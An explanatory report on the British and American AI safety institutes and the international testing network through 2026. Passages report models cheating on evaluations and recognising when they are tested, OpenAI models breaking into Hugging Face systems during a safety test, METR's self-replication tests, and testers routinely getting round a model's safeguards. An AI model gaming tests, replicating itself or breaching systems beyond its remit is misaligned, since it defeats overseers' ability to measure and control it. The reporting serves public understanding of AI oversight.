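Birtwistle was right to worry about bias, since the government said explicitly that the institute would not focus on it. Meyer's point about control has not held up, because the AI Security Institute now lists control, alignment and models' ability to evade human oversight among its research areas. It also studies how AI can influence people's views, which is a societal risk.

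On the day it renamed the institute, the government announced that it would work with Anthropic, whose models the institute tested, on using AI in public services. It hoped to make similar arrangements with other AI companies.

### The institute in 2026

Hogarth still chairs the institute. Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, is the director, and Leung became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. The government's latest Budget set aside another £500 million, but this also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

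The institute still gets access to leading models before release, but in September 2026 the US government interrupted that access. Ross Kelly (2026) reported in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior US official told Politico, "they're American companies".

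According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". The institute may lose access again. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out that the Trump administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear whether companies could share them with other governments.

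Perrigo wrote in 2025 that the institute's main attraction might be its stability, compared with the political uncertainty in Washington. He also noted that Britain had little jurisdiction over the most powerful AI companies. Britain's limited jurisdiction proved more important, because a decision in Washington was enough to disrupt the institute's work.

Britain has not passed the law that might have protected its access to AI models. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ilott and Leung wrote that November that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed the lack of legal powers to obtain models among ten gaps,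 and warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release".

The government may be seeking such a power through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers had proposed a clause giving them broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Parliament had not passed the bill by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office described the government's plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That announcement covered stricter rules for essential services and data centres, but did not mention requiring AI developers to submit their models for testing. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, instead asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

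## TIME on the US institute, the international network and the limits of safety tests

Unlike the British institute, the American one had no taskforce to build on. It got a director only in February 2024, three months after Harris announced the institute in London. Henshall reported in TIME that the job had gone to Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser to President Biden who had once worked in banking. An official told him that Kelly had helped develop Biden's executive order on AI from the beginning. She would manage the institute, and Elham Tabassi of NIST would lead its technical work.

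Kelly said her first priority was to carry out the tasks the order had given NIST. She also wanted to make the institute "a long-term asset for the country and the world".

### The agreement with Britain

On 1 April 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the British technology minister, announced that the two institutes would develop a common approach to testing, share information and consider exchanging staff. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

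Donelan told TIME the same day that the agreement "puts meat on the bones" of the cooperation the two governments had promised in November. She said the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" because the British institute was already fully functioning. She spoke more urgently in a joint interview with Raimondo for Reuters, reported in The Star's *US, Britain announce partnership on AI safety, testing* (2024), saying the next models were about to come out and would be "much, much more capable".

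Henshall's article noted that Britain had committed £100 million to its institute and the United States $10 million, although almost all the leading AI companies were American. Donelan denied that the Americans were contributing too little, and said they were also drawing on experts elsewhere in government. Later events partly support her. In November 2024 the US institute set up a taskforce on national security risks with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

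Donelan also told TIME that it would be wrong to "rush to legislate". Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, had promised a law that would make companies share their test results with the government. Labour has yet to pass that law.

### Kelly's case for safety

Pillay interviewed Kelly for TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), published that September. He asked what "AI safety" meant to her, since part of the institute's job was to define it. She took "a really broad view" that included present harms to privacy, harms from synthetic content (images, audio and text made by AI), and risks to national security and public safety.

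Pillay then asked whether safety and innovation were in tension. Kelly replied that she didn't think so, because "safety enables trust, which enables adoption, which enables innovation". Raimondo used almost the same words in a speech two months later, so this was evidently the department's standard argument.

The argument works best for faults that customers notice. A hospital will not buy a diagnostic system it cannot rely on, and a developer that fixes the system gains a market. But few people would stop using a chatbot because it might help a stranger make a weapon. For such dangers, trust gives companies a much weaker reason to spend time on tests, and Kelly did not say what other reason they would have.

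Pillay also raised reports of mould, leaks and pests in NIST's offices, and asked Kelly whether she had what she needed. She did not mention the buildings but said the institute "absolutely" had the resources to fulfil its mandate, helped by the people it was attracting and a consortium of 280 companies, universities and civil society groups. But later in the interview she said senators from both parties had told her, "we gave you 10 million, but it should have been 100 million".

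She cited the senators' remark as evidence that the institute would survive a change of president. When asked about a second Trump term, she called the science of AI safety "a fundamentally bipartisan issue" and pointed to a pending bill with support from both parties that would formally authorise the institute.

### How METR tested for self-replication

All these plans depended on tests that could find dangerous abilities. In March 2024, Henshall had reported in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* that such tests were far from ready. His main subject was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit with 20 staff. Beth Barnes founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral outside body should develop evaluations. METR had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government.

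METR first tested whether a model could replicate itself. To do so, a model would have to earn money, use it to acquire computing power and run more copies of itself, eventually spreading across the internet. Barnes worried about this because nobody could simply switch off an AI system that acted fully independently. Such tests also needed less specialist knowledge than tests for biological weapons. Fifteen companies had promised the Biden administration to check new models for the same ability.

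METR's researchers made the task as easy for the model as they could. They looked for the prompts that produced its best performance and gave it tools that would help. They also trained it further on skills it would need, such as searching many files for relevant information. The models of early 2024 still did badly. Even without the usual safety protections, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini gave vague answers when asked how they would spread copies of themselves.

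METR found this failure reassuring. The model had come nowhere near replicating itself even with so much help, so it would probably not manage it after release, when it would have less. It had fallen far enough short to leave a margin for error, so METR was also fairly confident that a slightly more powerful model would fail. Barnes expected that confidence to shrink as models improved, and she thought it was hard to rule out self-replication within five years.

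This reasoning depends on the testers finding the best ways to improve the model's performance, since someone else might discover a better prompt or tool after release. It also depends on the model using its full ability during the test, a condition that seemed easy to meet in early 2024.

### "The evals are not ready"

METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told Henshall that "the evals are not ready" and that AI would keep advancing while researchers worked on them. Tabassi, who was in charge of the US institute's technical work, said that she would not "pretend to say that we—NIST—have all of the answers" and that the field did not yet have a systematic way to evaluate AI models.

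Connor Leahy, who had praised the Bletchley summit, was much harsher about the tests. He thought METR and others could be complicit in "safetywashing", because companies could use immature tests to justify continuing dangerous development. He wanted an international ban on models above a certain size.

Barnes agreed that it would be best to stop building ever-larger models until people understood the risks better. But nobody had agreed to stop, and she thought METR's work helped in the meantime. She also thought it better for a company to publish a flawed testing plan, which could be improved, than to publish none. This is a good argument that testing is better than doing nothing, but it does not address Leahy's fear that tests make a ban less likely by persuading politicians that someone has the problem under control.

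Leahy also doubted METR's independence, because Barnes came from OpenAI and companies could cut off an evaluator that criticised them. METR made its staff sell any financial interests in companies that built the kinds of systems it tested, but it could not force companies to grant access. Barnes wanted governments to require them to. Painter said that, for now, METR's work was closer to a research collaboration than to external oversight.

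Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and advised Elon Musk's company xAI, said the attention given to testing had distracted people from "real governance things", such as international cooperation and laws making AI companies liable for damage. Barnes largely agreed. She did not think evaluations should be the only work on AI safety, but said they still needed a lot of work too.

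Liability and testing may be less separate than Hendrycks suggested. In *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, predicted that outside evaluations would become normal, because companies could use them to show they had taken care and so reduce their liability. If he is right, a stricter liability law would give companies another reason to pay for tests.

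### What evaluators report in 2026

Pillay's article, published in December 2024, showed how quickly tests could go out of date. That November, available models solved 2% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics questions. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2%. Hobbhahn told Pillay that good evaluations were "astonishingly hard" to design. He also warned that a company could train its model on the test, or that the model could get a high score in ways the testers had not intended.

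Both problems have become worse. In July 2026, evaluators told Axios for its article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they sometimes got days to examine a model before release, when they used to get weeks. Many also had to share one connection with other testers, and each could use it only up to a limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said models were cheating more and learning to recognise when they were being tested.

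This weakens the reasoning METR used in 2024. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently, so a poor result is now less clear evidence of what the model could do elsewhere. Models have also become capable enough to cause damage during testing. In July, during a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Hobbhahn concluded that release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or a company's internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. This seriously challenges the approach governments took at Bletchley Park, where the companies' main concession was to allow tests before release.

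Testing costs have also risen. Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI told Pillay that running evaluations could cost between $1,000 and $10,000 per model. By 2026, a client of the testing company EquiStamp wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws, and information about a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

Official guidance has progressed somewhat since Tabassi's admission. In early 2026 the US institute asked for comments on a draft guide to automated tests of language models. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Leahy's point about access also remains true, since companies still decide whether to let evaluators in. Chan said that "you have to stay on their good side".

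### The San Francisco meeting

The international network that Donelan had predicted held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which became chair. All except Kenya had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

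TIME called China's absence notable. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, but by then American politicians spoke of AI mainly as a contest with China. In a recorded message to the meeting, Senator Chuck Schumer said that the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that many thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1.

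That week the British and American institutes published their first joint findings on a model they had examined before its release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pillay later dated the findings to October. The institutes tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards stopped it from answering harmful requests. Testers could "routinely" get round the safeguards, and in most of the US institute's attempts the model gave answers it should have refused.

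This went further than the April agreement, which had promised only a joint test of a public model. The institutes had found a real weakness and told the public about it. Perrigo would soon complain that the British institute often failed to do so. They also noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models. Anthropic released the model despite the finding.

The network also ran a joint exercise that TIME did not mention. According to NIST's *FACT SHEET*, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages. They found small differences in method could affect the results. If so, two governments could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

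Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the meeting that he supported mandatory testing of advanced AI systems, but said "we also need to be really careful about how we do it". Anthropic already gave both institutes access, so mandatory testing would have changed less for it than for competitors that did not. Hobbhahn, who did not sell AI models, told Pillay a month later that mandatory outside testing was "basically a no-brainer".

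TIME said it was unclear what Trump's victory would mean for the US institute. Axios' *AI's global safety dance* reported that hardly anyone mentioned Trump in the opening session, though his return weighed on many people there. The organisers showed video messages from leaders of both parties in Congress, and Kelly again stressed that both had voted to fund her institute.

### The US institute under Trump

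In June 2025, Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained of "censorship and regulations" in the announcement, according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, was more hopeful. He thought the institute's core mission would continue under the new name, and that this reflected bipartisan support.

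He was right that it would keep testing models, but its remit is now much narrower than Kelly's definition of safety. The institute's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" but not privacy or synthetic content. The institute must also assess foreign rivals' systems, oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international standards, whereas Kelly had wanted to align standards with allies.

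The page also uses the institute's third name, adopted in the autumn of 2026. The federal government had by then begun using the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

The institute's new director, Collin Burns, lost the job in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic.

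In between, on 5 May, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would also let the institute test their models before release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the department removed the details from its website later that month.

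By June there were reports that officials had told the institute to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House about these reports in a letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), in which he praised NIST's experts as a "trusted resource" for American developers. Khanna raised the matter again in August, adding that the institute had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although Trump had told it to study them in his own AI plan.

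In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relied on two unnamed former officials. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought a closer connection to Trump could bring the institute more influence and money.

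The story also said that the institute had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. In July it published a joint assessment with the British institute of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST has also recently released a draft guide on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is open for comment until February 2027. The public can still read about the institute's methods and some of its work on Chinese models, but can less easily find out what it learns about American ones.

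Kelly expected support from both parties, and the institute got it in Congress, as the letters from Budd and Khanna show. That support did not protect the institute from the White House and has not increased its budget, which is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

Testing remains voluntary. In August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, the White House settled the details of tests for hacking ability. An official said the administration would discuss them with the companies (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, Trump asked leading developers for "tremendous self-policing".

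### The network without "safety"

The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, ten months after the British institute did the same. The network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). Its priorities in San Francisco had been synthetic content, testing and risk assessment, but it now concentrates on how to test.

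The United States stayed in the network but described its own aims differently. Raimondo had told the San Francisco meeting that governments "can't release models that are going to endanger people". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) listed the US institute's aims as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence".

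TIME expected international cooperation to continue, and it has. The network still had all ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, and it had just completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also described a paper in which the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible, except for details that could help an attacker or spoil a future test.
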